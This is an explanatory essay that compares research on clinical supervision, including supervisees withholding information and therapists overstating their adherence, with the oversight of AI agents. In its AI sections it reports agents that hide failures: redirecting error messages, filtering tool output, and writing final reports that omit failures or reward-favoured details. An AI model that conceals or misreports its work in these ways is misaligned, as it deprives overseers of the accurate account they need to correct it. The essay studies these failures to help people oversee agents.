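# Overseeing agents who know more about the case than the overseer: clinical supervision and AI agents

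## What is clinical supervision, and how is it like overseeing an AI agent?

In clinical supervision, an experienced clinician oversees the work of a less experienced one. Supervision is a standard part of training in psychotherapy, psychology, counselling and social work, and many clinicians continue it long after they qualify. The supervisor and supervisee usually meet regularly to discuss the supervisee's cases. The supervisor may never meet the patients and learns about them largely from the supervisee.

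People who use AI agents are often in a similar position. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as file readers, web browsers and code runners. When it finishes, it writes a message about what it did. The overseer, who is responsible for checking and correcting the work, may read little else. Supervision researchers have studied for decades how one person can be responsible for work they know mainly through someone else's account, and some of their findings may help overseers. But a finding about therapists does not automatically hold for software, so applying it to AI agents requires separate evidence.

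### Definition and purposes

Janine Bernard and Rodney Goodyear's textbook gives a widely quoted definition of clinical supervision. In the 2019 wording, quoted in *Exploring influences of supervision on psychotherapists' professional development* (Rønnestad, Orlinsky and Willutzki, 2024), supervision is an intervention that a more senior member of a profession provides to a more junior colleague. The relationship is "evaluative and hierarchical, extends over time", and serves three purposes at once: developing the supervisee's professional skill, monitoring the quality of the service patients receive, and controlling entry to the profession.

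These purposes can conflict. A trainee can learn a lot from discussing a session that went badly, but the supervisor may later decide whether the trainee qualifies, which gives the trainee a reason to hold things back. *Contributory Factors to Self‐Disclosure in Clinical Supervision* brings together interview studies whose themes include performance anxiety.

ASPPB's *Combined Supervision Guidelines* (2020), from the association of psychology licensing boards in the United States and Canada, name protection of the public as a paramount goal and make supervisors responsible for overseeing all aspects of the service. In New South Wales, HPCA's *Guidelines for supervision* likewise give the supervisor of a provisional psychologist oversight of all the work, partly because the supervisor has to teach the newcomer which issues to bring to supervision and how to present what is important about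 them. This reason matters for AI agents too, because a supervisee can leave out something vital in good faith if it did not look important.

Responsibility also separates supervision from consultation, in which a clinician asks a colleague for advice but remains responsible for the patient. Rønnestad and colleagues explain that the supervisor is responsible for the patient when the supervisee is a student or does not yet have a licence. Later in a career, supervision is often voluntary, more collegial, and more about solving problems than about evaluation. In the international survey that Rønnestad and colleagues analysed, 85% of therapists reported that supervision had a positive influence on their current development, and only 2.5% reported a negative one. These figures reflect therapists' opinions of their own development and don't show whether patients did any better.

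### An ordinary supervision hour

Formats vary by profession. Among 125 allied health staff surveyed for *Effectiveness of allied health clinical supervision*, supervision was usually a monthly one-to-one meeting of 46 to 60 minutes. Any one patient can get much less time than that. *Objective coding of content and techniques in workplace-based supervision of an EBT* (Dorsey, Kerns and colleagues, 2018) analysed 438 audio recordings from public mental health services in Washington State, in which 28 supervisors and 70 clinicians discussed a structured therapy for traumatised children. Meetings averaged 26 minutes and covered about two cases, which left 12.4 minutes per case.

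The researchers' coding of the recordings gives a fair picture of such a meeting. The supervisee describes what has happened with each family, one case at a time. The supervisor asks questions to gather information (97% of meetings), offers support (99%), explains a point of method (93%) and suggests what to do next (86%). Crises, case management and other practical matters come up in almost every meeting. In 64% of meetings the supervisor also checks adherence, meaning how far the clinician used the techniques that the treatment prescribes. According to the coders, supervisors seemed to do this through informal questions, without a checklist.

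Nearly all of this rests on the supervisee's spoken account. Supervisors have four other sources of information, and in Washington they used most of them rarely:

- **Notes.** Supervisors went through the clinician's progress notes in 6% of meetings. Elsewhere notes matter far more. Supervisors interviewed for *Improving the quality of counseling and clinical supervision in opioid treatment programs* relied heavily on documentation to judge how counsellors were performing. Notes are still self-report, since the clinician writes them.
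- **Recordings.** Supervisors reviewed actual practice in 5% of meetings, and even that figure includes looking at material from the session, such as a child's written account of the trauma. *A guide for self-help guides* (2024) describes recordings as extremely helpful for supervision but relatively rare in routine practice, and suggests that worries about data protection and storage play a part.
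- **Live observation.** The supervisor sits in on the session or watches it through a screen or video link. This costs as much time as the session itself.
- **Patient measures.** Supervisors discussed symptom monitoring in nearly half of the meetings, mostly briefly. Dorsey and colleagues think the state's long-standing emphasis on assessment may explain why the figure was even that high.

The supervisors in this study were trained in the therapy and had volunteered to record themselves, so ordinary practice elsewhere may involve even less checking. The recordings also missed informal conversations outside the scheduled meetings. Even so, this practice differs clearly from what the textbooks describe. Carol Falender and Edward Shafranske's 2004 definition, which *Perspectives on Supervision* presents alongside Bernard and Goodyear's, lists observation as part of supervision.

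### An AI agent's task, from instruction to final report

Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to fix a fault in a program. The software around the model, known as the scaffold, passes the model the instruction and a list of tools. The model may first write a plan to read the configuration file, change the relevant code, and run the tests. It then requests a tool call, for example to open a file. The scaffold carries out the call and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model stops requesting calls and writes its final report, a message telling the user what it did and what resulted. The developer, who may have been doing something else in the meantime, reads the report, perhaps glances at the changed code, and moves on.

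Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, distinguish three records of such a session: the plan and the final report, which the agent writes, and the log, in which the scaffold records the tool calls and their results as they happen. They studied 5,851 sessions of real developers at work, most of them in Anthropic's Claude Code, across fifteen model versions. The sessions contained 355,942 tool calls, about 65 for each session that had any. The final reports referred to roughly one action in eleven.

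The result is separate from all three records. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) gives the example of an agent that finishes with the message "Your flight has been booked". The result is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

Each of the clinical supervisor's sources of information has a rough counterpart in overseeing an AI agent. This comparison is an inference from how the two kinds of work are organised, and no study has tested it as a whole.

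| Clinical supervision | AI agent | Who or what produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken account | Final report, and answers to follow-up questions | The supervisee or the agent |
| Progress notes | Plan and running commentary | The supervisee or the agent |
| Recording of a session | Log | Recording equipment or the scaffold |
| Live observation | Watching the agent while it works | The supervisor or the overseer |
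| Patient measures | Checks on the end result, such as a search for the reservation | The patient, or a test independent of the agent's account |

### The context gap and the capability gap

An overseer can misjudge an agent's work for two reasons. One is a context gap, where the agent has seen facts about the case that the overseer has not. The other is a capability gap, where the agent is more skilled than the overseer, even if both have seen the same facts.

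*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of a context gap. An AI assistant tries to install graphics software for a user, and the installation fails. The user would have understood the error messages, but the assistant has redirected them so that the computer discards them. The user therefore sees no errors and may conclude that the installation worked.

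*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates the capability gap with an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture. The reader can see every line but lacks the competence to tell whether the proof is correct.

Lang and Forré describe both problems with the same notation. An evaluator cares about certain features of the work, such as "the tests pass" or "the proof is correct", and places a value R on each one. If λ is the degree to which the work really has a feature, its true worth is the sum of λ × R over all the features. The evaluator doesn't know λ, so she rates the work as the sum of ε × R, where ε is her belief about how far each feature is present. Her error is therefore the sum of (ε − λ) × R. A context gap makes ε differ from λ because she saw only part of what happened, and a capability gap can make them differ even when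 she saw everything.

The two gaps need different remedies. Showing the user the discarded error message solves the installation problem, but giving the reader of the proof a longer record of how the agent produced it may not help at all. A clinical supervisor is usually more skilled than the supervisee but has seen less of the case, so a recording is very useful because the supervisor can judge what it shows. An overseer of an AI agent may face both gaps at once. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) mention the experienced developer who uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language. This developer has not followed the agent's steps and is also less able than usual to judge them. Lessons from clinical supervision help mainly with the context gap and should not be expected to close the gap in skill.

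Closing the context gap completely is also impractical. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that the person or model overseeing AI agents would have to receive and process every tool call, document and step of reasoning, which would defeat the purpose of delegating. A supervisor who attended every session would have the same problem.

Overseers also have private information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models an agent that has information about the quality of the action it proposes and a person who knows what she wants. In some cases in the model, the agent's information shows that the action is harmful and that stopping would help, but the person relies on her earlier expectations and decides not to check. Tong attributes this avoidable harm to the lack of a credible way for the two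 to communicate about the need for oversight. The result is mathematical, so its relevance to real agents depends on how closely they resemble the model.

### Who has drawn the comparison

The most direct use of clinical supervision as a model for AI is *Alignment Plausibility*, a July 2026 proposal about chatbots that people turn to for mental health support. Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) argue that developers have concentrated on acute dangers such as suicidal messages and neglected harms that build up over weeks: growing dependency, avoidance of difficult situations, and distorted beliefs that the chatbot reinforces. These harms can develop without any single message looking dangerous, so filters that examine one message at a time will miss them.

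They argue that society already guards against such harms in human therapists at three levels. Professional codes set out values, training instils them, and supervisors watch for drift once therapists are at work. They want the same three levels for AI in healthcare. At the third, overseers would follow conversations over time, with clear routes for escalating concerns and reporting adverse events. A developer who could show that all three levels were consistent with safe and positive outcomes would have demonstrated "alignment plausibility". The term is modelled on biological plausibility, the causal rationale that developers of new health products typically offer to regulators.

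Williams and colleagues make a persuasive case for looking at whole relationships instead of single messages, but the rest is still a proposal. Their worked example, TheraGPT, is a fictional product, and they acknowledge that the science for measuring alignment is far less mature than the physiology behind biological plausibility. They also assume that supervision catches drift in human therapists. They borrow its regular schedule, long view and escalation routes, but their overseer would examine the conversations directly. This avoids the most awkward feature of clinical supervision, the supervisor's dependence on the supervisee's own account.

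Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), a group mostly at Google, drew on a different branch of medicine in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. They built a system, g-AMIE, modeled on how physicians oversee nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, it interviewed a patient without giving individual medical advice, then wrote a structured case note and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician later reviewed both alongside the full transcript and could edit them, approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The physician remained accountable for the decision.

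In 60 simulated consultations with actors, g-AMIE took better histories and wrote better case summaries than clinicians working under the same restrictions. Vedadi and colleagues caution that the set-up did not reproduce existing practice and probably understated what clinicians can do. They also found that physician oversight has no standard protocol, so they designed one.

The blogger yondonfu makes a looser comparison in *Supervising unreliable experts*, likening AI oversight to the peer reviews and retrospectives that organisations use to manage fallible specialists. The post also notes that supervisors pick up useful knowledge of the field as they supervise. A separate line of work uses AI to help supervise human clinicians. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists*, by da Silva, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), reviews this work.

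Clinical supervision involves a patient, a clinician and a supervisor, but an AI agent's user is often both the person the work is for and the person who must check it. This complicates all of these analogies. Mitchell and colleagues describe the strain on users of trying to get something done while also approving the agent's actions, judging their safety and anticipating their consequences.

### How AI agents differ from supervisees

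**An AI agent leaves a log.** A therapy recording needs equipment, consent and a storage policy, whereas the scaffold routinely logs an agent's tool calls. The agent still affects what the log contains, because it chooses the commands. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent ran a program that checks code for faults and filtered the output down to a single line giving the number of files checked. The log of such a step is genuine but may lack the warnings a reviewer needs.

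**An AI agent can run the same case again.** A clinical supervisor cannot return a patient to the start of treatment to try it a second time. Developers can restore the files and repeat the task, as Anthropic recommends for testing, because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time will succeed in three independent runs out of three only about 42% of the time (0.75³). Repeated runs show how reliable an agent is on a task, but they cannot establish what happened in the original run. They also require a safe copy of the environment if the task involves sending emails or moving money.

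**An AI agent works at far greater volume.** Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents generate actions and outputs faster than people can meaningfully review them. If an overseer spent 12.4 minutes on an average coding session from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, the same time a Washington supervisor gave a case, they would have about eleven seconds for each tool call.

**Developers can train an AI agent on the grades its reports receive.** Supervisees have an incentive to look good, because the supervisor may control their entry to the profession. The effect can be more direct with an AI agent, because training adjusts the model itself towards whatever earned high ratings. Lang and colleagues analysed this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of a model's behaviour and training favours the kind they prefer. If the raters see only part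 of what happened, the method rewards behaviour that looks good to them. The researchers proved, under simplifying assumptions, that when the resulting behaviour falls short of the true optimum, it makes results appear better than they are, sacrifices real performance to make a good impression, or does both.

Their proof does not cover agents that report their own results to the rater, so applying it to final reports is an inference. The inference is reasonable because a grader who sees only the report sees even less than the raters in the model. A grader who compares the report with the log could instead reward accuracy, including accurate reports of failure.

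## What do supervisees withhold, and why?

Most supervisees withhold something from their supervisors. In the best-known surveys, between about 60% and 97% admit to it. Researchers use the term nondisclosure for deciding not to share relevant information. The rates depend heavily on the question asked, and much of what supervisees withhold has little to do with patients. A supervisor who relies on self-report mainly needs to know how often supervisees hide mistakes in treatment, and why.

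### How many supervisees withhold something

Much of the later research builds on a 1996 survey by Ladany, Hill, Corbett and Nutt. They asked trainees in clinical and counselling psychology what they had not told their supervisors and why. According to Foskett (2018), in *Understanding Supervisee Nondisclosures in Supervision with Videorecording Review*, 97.2% of the 108 trainees had withheld something.

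Later papers disagree about what the 97.2% figure measures. *Contributory Factors to Self‐Disclosure in Clinical Supervision* reports it as the share of trainees who hid negative feelings about their supervisors, but Žvelc and Žvelc (2021), in *Supervisees’ experience of non-disclosure in psychotherapy supervision*, put that share at 90%. Cook, Welfare and Romero, who based their study on Ladany's categories, describe 97.2% as the share who withheld any information at all, which fits the other accounts better. *Contributory Factors* also reports that about 44% of the trainees withheld clinical mistakes, such as forgetting to follow up a referral. That number is second-hand and comes from the same passage as the doubtful description of the 97.2%, so it is only a rough indication.

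Yourman and Farber, also in 1996, asked how often supervisees withheld or distorted information. According to Žvelc and Žvelc, between 30% and 40% did so at least occasionally. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy cites another result from the same survey: 47% told their supervisors what the supervisors wanted to hear, at moderate to high frequency. This leaves the supervisor with a false picture as well as an incomplete one.

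Mehr, Ladany and Caskie (2010) asked 204 trainees about just their most recent supervision session, offering six categories of withheld information, with examples. In that session, 84.3% had withheld something. Usually neither the trainee nor the supervisor had raised the topic.

Cook, Welfare and Romero's 2018 survey used a stricter criterion, asking counselling trainees on placement to describe a time when they "decided not to share something you thought was significant" with their current supervisor. Of the 110 who answered, 66 (60%) gave an example. The researchers counted answers such as "N/A" as never having withheld anything and excluded another 42 people who left the questions blank, so the true share could be higher or lower.

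In 2020 Cook, Welfare and Jones surveyed 107 American counsellors who had graduated but were not yet fully licensed. Each rated 30 topics on a scale from 1 (fully disclosed) to 7 (decided not to disclose). Nearly all (95.3%) had held something back on at least one topic, and 53.3% had withheld at least one topic completely. Only 10.5% of those who received the questionnaire returned a usable one.

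| Survey | Supervisees | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladany and colleagues, 1996 | 108 psychology trainees | Anything withheld, over about 15 sessions on average | 97.2% |
| Mehr and colleagues, 2010 | 204 trainees | Anything withheld in the latest session, with categories and examples | 84.3% |
| Cook and colleagues, 2018 | 110 counselling trainees | Something significant withheld from the current supervisor | 60% |
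| Cook and colleagues, 2020 | 107 counsellors before full licensing | Any of 30 topics, at least partly withheld | 95.3% |
| Žvelc and Žvelc, 2021 | 50 psychotherapy supervisees in Slovenia | Anything withheld in the session just finished, without categories | 21% of 90 sessions |

The figures in the table differ partly because they cover different periods. If a supervisee had a 21% chance of withholding something in any one session, the chance of doing so at least once in fifteen sessions would be 1 − 0.79¹⁵, or about 97%. The lowest and highest figures could therefore describe much the same behaviour. This calculation assumes that all supervisees are equally likely to withhold and that sessions are independent, which is surely too simple. If some supervisees withhold often and others never do, the figure for fifteen sessions would be lower.

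The threshold for withholding also affects the figures. The 2020 survey counted any rating from 2 to 6 as partial withholding, so a counsellor who had been almost completely open about every topic could still fall within the 95.3%. The 2018 trainees, by contrast, had to think of something significant and write it down.

Neither point explains why Mehr's trainees reported withholding in 84% of single sessions and the Slovenian supervisees in only 21%. Žvelc and Žvelc suggest that a list of categories helps people remember what they withheld and makes admitting it feel less shameful, since the researcher has evidently heard it before. Their participants were also older (41 on average, against 29) and trained at private institutes where supervision was less formally evaluative. The two surveys differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributed.

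### Harmless silence and hidden mistakes

Supervisees cannot report everything, and some matters are private. According to Žvelc and Žvelc, Ladany's team saw withholding personal matters as a good sign, because trainees have to set priorities. But private matters can affect treatment. In the 2018 survey, one trainee kept quiet about a client who reminded her of her late mother because she did not want to talk about her grief. The effect of that grief on her work with the client was a proper subject for supervision, even though the grief itself was private.

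Complaints about the supervisor are among the most common things supervisees hide. They were the largest category in the 2018 survey, with 18 of the 66 examples, and in the 2020 survey the thirteen topics that counsellors most often withheld completely all concerned supervision rather than clients. Supervisees who hide these complaints may also withhold information about their cases. Foskett cites a 1983 study by Moskowitz and Rupert of trainees in conflict with their supervisors. Among those who had kept the conflict to themselves, a third reported case details selectively. A quarter of supervisees pretended to follow the supervisor's advice while doing something else.

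Clinical mistakes made up 15 of the 66 examples that Cook and colleagues collected in 2018, and were described by about 14% of everyone who answered. Each trainee described only one incident, so others may have hidden mistakes as well. Some mistakes were trivial, such as a trainee falling behind on her notes and soon catching up. Others were serious. One trainee had failed to ask a chronically suicidal client about suicidal thoughts during a session, and another wrote that her inexperience had put a client in danger. Some examples outside the "mistakes" category also involved risk. A school counselling trainee knew that a student was drinking on campus and said nothing, which was classed as a general observation about a client.

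The 2020 survey gives a better idea of proportion because it recorded how much counsellors disclosed about each topic. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts and exclude counsellors who said a topic had never come up.

| Topic | Counsellors for whom it had come up | Held back at least partly | Withheld completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about a client | 98 | 21% | 1% |
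| Clinical mistake | 103 | 31% | 1% |
| Unprofessional behaviour with a client | 44 | 66% | 5% |
| Unfavourable interaction with a client | 66 | 74% | 2% |
| Negative reaction to the supervisor | 77 | 92% | 31% |

Only one counsellor had completely concealed a clinical mistake. This fits an older study by Walsh and colleagues (2002), which asked participants to think of a mistake and write down whom they had told. According to Žvelc and Žvelc, 90% of them had told their supervisor. So supervisees seem to mention most of the mistakes they recognise. They are much less open about unprofessional behaviour, which reflects on their character as well as their skill.

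Partial accounts may be the larger problem for a supervisor. A counsellor might say that a session went badly without explaining what she did to cause it. The supervisor believes the counsellor has been open about it, and so has no particular reason to ask more. The scale cannot show whether the counsellor left out a detail or the main point.

### The reasons supervisees give

The trainees in the 2018 survey also gave reasons for their decisions, most often the wish to make a good impression (13 of 66). Three other reasons came up eight times each: negative feelings such as embarrassment, the belief that the matter was unimportant, and a supervisor who seemed incompetent or was unavailable. This order should not be given much weight because the numbers are small and the researchers assigned one reason to each answer, even where a trainee had mentioned several. The two coders also initially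 disagreed about 23 of the reasons.

**Evaluation.** Trainees withheld things they feared would lower their supervisor's opinion of them. One had done something her supervisor had told her not to do, and kept quiet because she did not want to seem incompetent. Another did not mention her unease about seeing a male client alone because she feared her supervisor would stop trusting her with future clients.

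Some supervisees withhold things out of shame. A student affairs trainee hid his lack of confidence in counselling theories because he felt "inadequate" and "embarrassed". Shame overlaps with worry about evaluation, but Žvelc and Žvelc also found it among supervisees who reported no such worry, including one who was ashamed of being attracted to a client.

**A poor relationship.** Mehr and colleagues found that trainees who felt they had a strong working relationship with their supervisor withheld less. This is a correlation, and withholding may also make the relationship worse.

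For *Predoctoral Interns' Nondisclosure in Supervision*, Hess, Knox and colleagues (2008) interviewed 14 psychology interns in the last months of their training and asked each to describe one important thing they had withheld from their supervisor. The study therefore doesn't show how common withholding is. The eight interns with good supervisory relationships had mostly hidden personal reactions to clients, so a good relationship evidently does not guarantee openness about clinical work. The six with problematic relationships had hidden their general dissatisfaction with supervision. Fear of evaluation was typical in both groups.

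**Unimportance** as a reason for withholding covers very different cases. The trainee with late notes was probably right that the lateness did not matter. Another trainee's client had made sexual comments about her body and voice. She told herself that she had misunderstood him and that he would stop if she ignored it. The researchers coded this as unimportance too, but it reads more like avoiding a difficult conversation. A supervisor who never hears about either incident cannot tell the two apart.

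Some trainees withheld information because they expected the supervisor to act on it. One learned that a schoolchild had started self-harming again. She knew that her supervisor would have to inform the principal, who would tell the parents. She judged that the injuries were not life-threatening and wanted to protect her rapport with the child. She may have meant well, but by not telling her supervisor, she made a decision that belonged to the supervisor.

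### How supervisees judge whether it is safe to speak

*Contributory Factors to Self‐Disclosure in Clinical Supervision* (2025) is a meta-ethnography, which means it compares the interpretations in eight qualitative studies, covering 180 supervisees, and builds a common explanation from them. Its main conclusion is that supervisees disclose strategically, estimating how the supervisor will react and weighing the risk of speaking against the likely benefit.

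Supervisees base their estimates on how the supervisor responded to earlier admissions, whether the supervisor ever talks about their own difficulties, and how much room there is for disagreement. One supervisee told her supervisor about problems in her personal life, and the supervisor replied that she had to learn to put such things aside. After that she felt unable to explain that the difficulty was about being vulnerable. A single dismissive answer can therefore stop a supervisee from discussing a subject, and the supervisor may never find out.

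Supervisees also consider who else might learn what they tell a supervisor. In one of the studies, a trainee knew that a course instructor watched videos of her supervision sessions, and she was afraid of what the instructor might learn. Confusion about what supervision is for also contributes to withholding, because trainees who don't know what the supervisor expects to hear have to guess.

The benefits of speaking up can seem small compared with the costs. A newly qualified psychologist described weighing the costs and seeing no reason to raise an issue "until a problem arose". This was sensible from her point of view, but it means the supervisor gets the warning only after the harm has started, when it is least useful.

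Supervisees in two of the studies found it easier to talk about their reactions to clients when the supervisor asked about them. But one trainee in the 2018 survey lied when her supervisor asked whether anything was hindering their relationship, and said it was fine. She blamed the difference in power, the video recording and doubts about confidentiality.

The meta-ethnography explains these decisions well, but it does not independently confirm the surveys, because 110 of its 180 participants came from the 2018 survey. Hess and colleagues' 14 interns are also among the 180. A single reviewer did most of the synthesis, and no one has yet tested the resulting framework on new supervisees.

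### When the person who needs the truth also gives the grade

Trainees know that the supervisor who needs to hear about their mistakes may also decide whether they pass. One trainee in the meta-ethnography said, "This is a course; after all, we will be graded." *Factors of Supervision and the Impact on Intentional Nondisclosure by Counselors-in-Training* describes the resulting pressure to withhold anything that could reflect badly on trainees or their supervisors.

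The conflict continues after supervisees qualify. Employers had assigned supervisors to about half of the counsellors in the 2020 survey, and Cook and colleagues point out that a workplace supervisor may also be the counsellor's manager. One British psychologist in the meta-ethnography said that management supervision exists to check whether people can do the job, so she did not want to tell someone in that dual role what she was doing badly.

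Separating advising from grading is the obvious remedy, and supervisees already do something like it on their own. In Ladany's survey, as Cook and colleagues report, 53% of those who withheld something from their supervisor told a peer in the field, and 15% of the trainees consulted another supervisor. Much of the withheld information had reached someone, but often someone with no authority over the case. A confidential adviser who plays no part in grading may likewise hear more, but the person legally responsible for the patient still doesn't know what was withheld.

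The Slovenian results fit the idea that people speak more freely when less depends on what they say, but differences in age, training and the question asked make them weak evidence. It is plausible but unproven that having separate clinical and managerial supervisors increases disclosure, and *Contributory Factors* calls for a quantitative study of the effect.

### What supervisees cannot tell a researcher

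All of this evidence relies on people telling researchers what they had not told a supervisor. Anonymity makes this easier, but some respondents will still have left out the worst cases. To get closer to what trainees were thinking during supervision, Foskett played video of the sessions back to three of them and asked, but they still chose what to reveal.

Supervisees can report only what they noticed. Hess and colleagues distinguish deliberate withholding from the unintentional kind, in which supervisees fail to convey how complex a case is or don't know what they should mention. Their study and the surveys by Cook and colleagues cover only deliberate withholding. A therapist who misses a sign of suicidal intent will truthfully say that she withheld nothing. Finding such omissions requires comparing the therapist's account with a recording of the session.

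### Which reasons could apply to an AI agent?

None of these studies involved AI agents, so applying their findings to agents is an inference. The term "nondisclosure" also implies a deliberate choice, but a fact missing from an agent's final report shows only that it was omitted. Calling the omission nondisclosure would require separate evidence that the agent had identified the fact as relevant and left it out on purpose.

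Shame is the least useful explanation to apply to AI agents, because an agent's report can omit a failure even if the agent feels nothing like embarrassment. A history of harsh reactions is also less relevant when an agent starts each session with no memory of earlier ones.

Grading can lead AI agents, like trainees, to withhold failures, because training on graded reports can favour reports that leave them out. Unlike a trainee, an agent need not anticipate a grade for this to happen. Warmth and reassurance may help a frightened trainee, but they do not change what the graders rewarded. The closer equivalent for an agent would be to change the grading, for example by rewarding honest admissions of failure.

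The case of the trainee who kept quiet about the self-harming child also suggests that if developers reward an agent mainly for finishing tasks, the agent could tend to leave out information that would lead the user to stop the task. The surveys cannot show whether this happens, but the possibility gives overseers a reason to look especially for omitted facts that would have changed their decision.

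Of the reasons supervisees withhold information, the belief that it is unimportant may carry over most easily to AI agents, because it requires no motive to look good. Every final report leaves something out, and those that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied omitted most of the agent's actions. An agent could omit a skipped test because it judged other details more important. Supervisees in the meta-ethnography wanted supervisors to explain their expectations at the outset. An overseer can do the same for an agent by listing events that every report must include, such as failed commands, skipped checks and changes outside the requested files. The list would help only when the agent recognises that an event belongs on it.

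## How accurate are clinicians' honest accounts of their work?

Clinicians who hide nothing can still give a supervisor a wrong account of a session. Researchers who compare therapists' reports with recordings usually find that therapists overstate how much they used the treatment's techniques. In one set of 100 sessions, therapists typically reported seven techniques where trained listeners heard three. Those therapists knew that the researchers had the recordings, so deliberate deception probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

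Nearly all of this research concerns adherence, which observers can score by listening to a session. It provides much less evidence about how accurately therapists describe their patients, which a supervisor also needs to know.

### A trial of three ways to ask

The most useful study is a 2022 trial by Becker-Haimes, Marcus and colleagues, *A Randomized Trial to Identify Accurate Measurement Methods for Adherence*. It examined cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a group of structured treatments that help people change unhelpful patterns of thinking and behaviour. The researchers recruited 126 clinicians from 27 community mental health agencies. Each clinician recorded up to three sessions, each with a different client, for a total of 288 clients with an average age of 13. The researchers randomly assigned each clinician to one of three methods of reporting on those sessions and compared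 the reports with observers' ratings of the recordings.

The observers listened for 12 CBT techniques and rated each from 1 (absent) to 7 (used extensively). One is behavioural activation, in which the therapist shows a client how enjoyable activities can improve mood. Trained observers tend to agree on such ratings. In *Linking organizational climate for evidence-based practice implementation to observed clinician behavior*, which used the same scale, agreement between observers ranged from .76 to .95 (1 is perfect) across the techniques.

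The trial's protocol, *A randomized trial to identify accurate and cost-effective fidelity measurement methods* (Beidas, Maclean and colleagues, 2016), explains how each method was meant to work.

For **self-report**, clinicians rated themselves on the same 12 techniques, using a form they filled in within 48 hours of the session. To give this method a fair chance, the researchers defined every technique on the form and gave clinicians 30 minutes of training, with written examples of therapist behaviour and how each should be rated.

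For **chart-stimulated recall**, clinicians brought the client's file to an interview within a week of the session. The interviewer, a trained research assistant, asked them to talk through the session and noted each CBT technique they described. The interviewer then went through a private list of techniques, asked about any that had not come up, and followed up on how fully and skilfully the clinician had used them. The interviewer decided the scores. Assessors in medicine developed this method to examine how doctors make decisions about patients.

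For **behavioural rehearsal**, clinicians also met a research assistant within a week. They picked from a list the techniques they had used in the session, then role-played how they had used each one with the client. The assistant scored the performance.

Becker-Haimes and colleagues calculated three scores for every session: the rating of the most extensively used technique, the average rating of the techniques used, and the number of techniques. Self-report and chart-stimulated recall overstated adherence. Scores from rehearsal did not differ significantly from scores from observation on any of the three measures.

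Beidas and colleagues had predicted that chart-stimulated recall would be the most accurate way to measure adherence, because the file would help the clinician remember and the interviewer could clear up misunderstandings. They also considered it the closest of the three methods to existing supervision. Its poor result is therefore worrying for supervisors, many of whom do something similar but less thorough, without a list of techniques or training in scoring the answers.

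### How much clinicians overstated

*Should We Use Clinician Self-Report to Tailor Implementation Strategies?* (Schriger, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) gives more detailed figures for the clinicians who used self-report. The table gives the median for 100 sessions by 36 clinicians.

| Score | Clinicians' own ratings | Observers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of techniques used, out of 12 | 7 | 3 |
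| Most extensively used technique, from 1 to 7 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Average for the techniques used, from 1 to 7 | 3.86 | 2.63 |

Schriger and colleagues found that the gap between what clinicians reported and what observers heard grew with experience, so a supervisor couldn't correct for it by marking every report down by the same amount. For each extra year in practice, clinicians reported 0.12 more techniques per session, while observers heard 0.05 fewer. Over ten years, that widens the gap by about 1.7 techniques. A supervisor who had only the reports would conclude that the most experienced clinicians used the most CBT, the opposite of what the recordings suggested.

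This result needs repeating because the study included only 36 clinicians and did not correct for the number of comparisons. Using fewer techniques isn't necessarily worse, since a therapist may do better to spend a whole session on one. But greater depth does not seem to explain the difference, because observers also gave the more experienced clinicians lower ratings for the technique they used most extensively.

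Beidas and colleagues had suggested three reasons why self-report might be inaccurate. Clinicians may under-report a technique because they do not recognise its technical name. They may want to look good. And they see so many clients each week that they may forget what happened in a particular session. The definitions on the form should have reduced the confusion over names, and the 48-hour deadline should have reduced forgetting, yet clinicians still overstated substantially. They may also apply a looser standard than observers do, for instance by counting a few encouraging remarks about going out more as behavioural activation.

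### Can acting out a session replace a recording?

Becker-Haimes and colleagues conclude that rehearsal may sometimes replace direct observation, which takes far more resources. Their results look promising, but there are several reasons for caution.

The trial may have been too small to detect a modest difference. Beidas and colleagues planned for 45 clinicians per method, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.56 standard deviations, conventionally a medium-sized effect, but they ended up with 41 to 43. They also counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below .01, rather than the usual .05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods really gave the same scores. A stricter cut-off reduces false positives but makes a real difference easier to miss. Showing that two methods are equivalent requires a different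 test, in which researchers decide in advance how large a difference they could tolerate and then show that the real one is smaller.

According to Schriger and colleagues, chart-stimulated recall (talking a session through) did not differ significantly from rehearsal (acting it out) in the trial. Rehearsal did not differ significantly from observation, but chart-stimulated recall did differ from observation. "Not significantly different" therefore can't be read as "the same", and the advantage of rehearsal over chart-stimulated recall is less certain than the headline result suggests.

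Rehearsal scores can also match observers' scores on average without matching them in every session. Suppose observers rate two sessions 2 and 6, and the rehearsal score is 4 for both. The averages are identical, but rehearsal has overstated one session and understated the other. Matching averages may be good enough for a researcher comparing agencies, but they are much less useful to a supervisor worried about one client.

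Rehearsal still relies partly on self-report, since the clinician chooses which techniques to act out. If she forgets that she used one, nobody asks her to demonstrate it. If she wrongly believes she used one, she may still perform it convincingly. A role-play shows what a clinician can do, which may differ from what she did with a client. It could show a supervisor how a trainee asks about suicidal thoughts, but not whether the trainee asked a particular client about them in their last session.

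Rehearsal did not inflate the scores as the interviews did, perhaps because the assessor could judge the performance directly. A clinician might say in an interview that she challenged a child's frightening thoughts, and the interviewer has to guess how thoroughly. If her role-play consists of two sentences of reassurance, the assessor can hear that she barely challenged the thoughts. The trial did not test this explanation.

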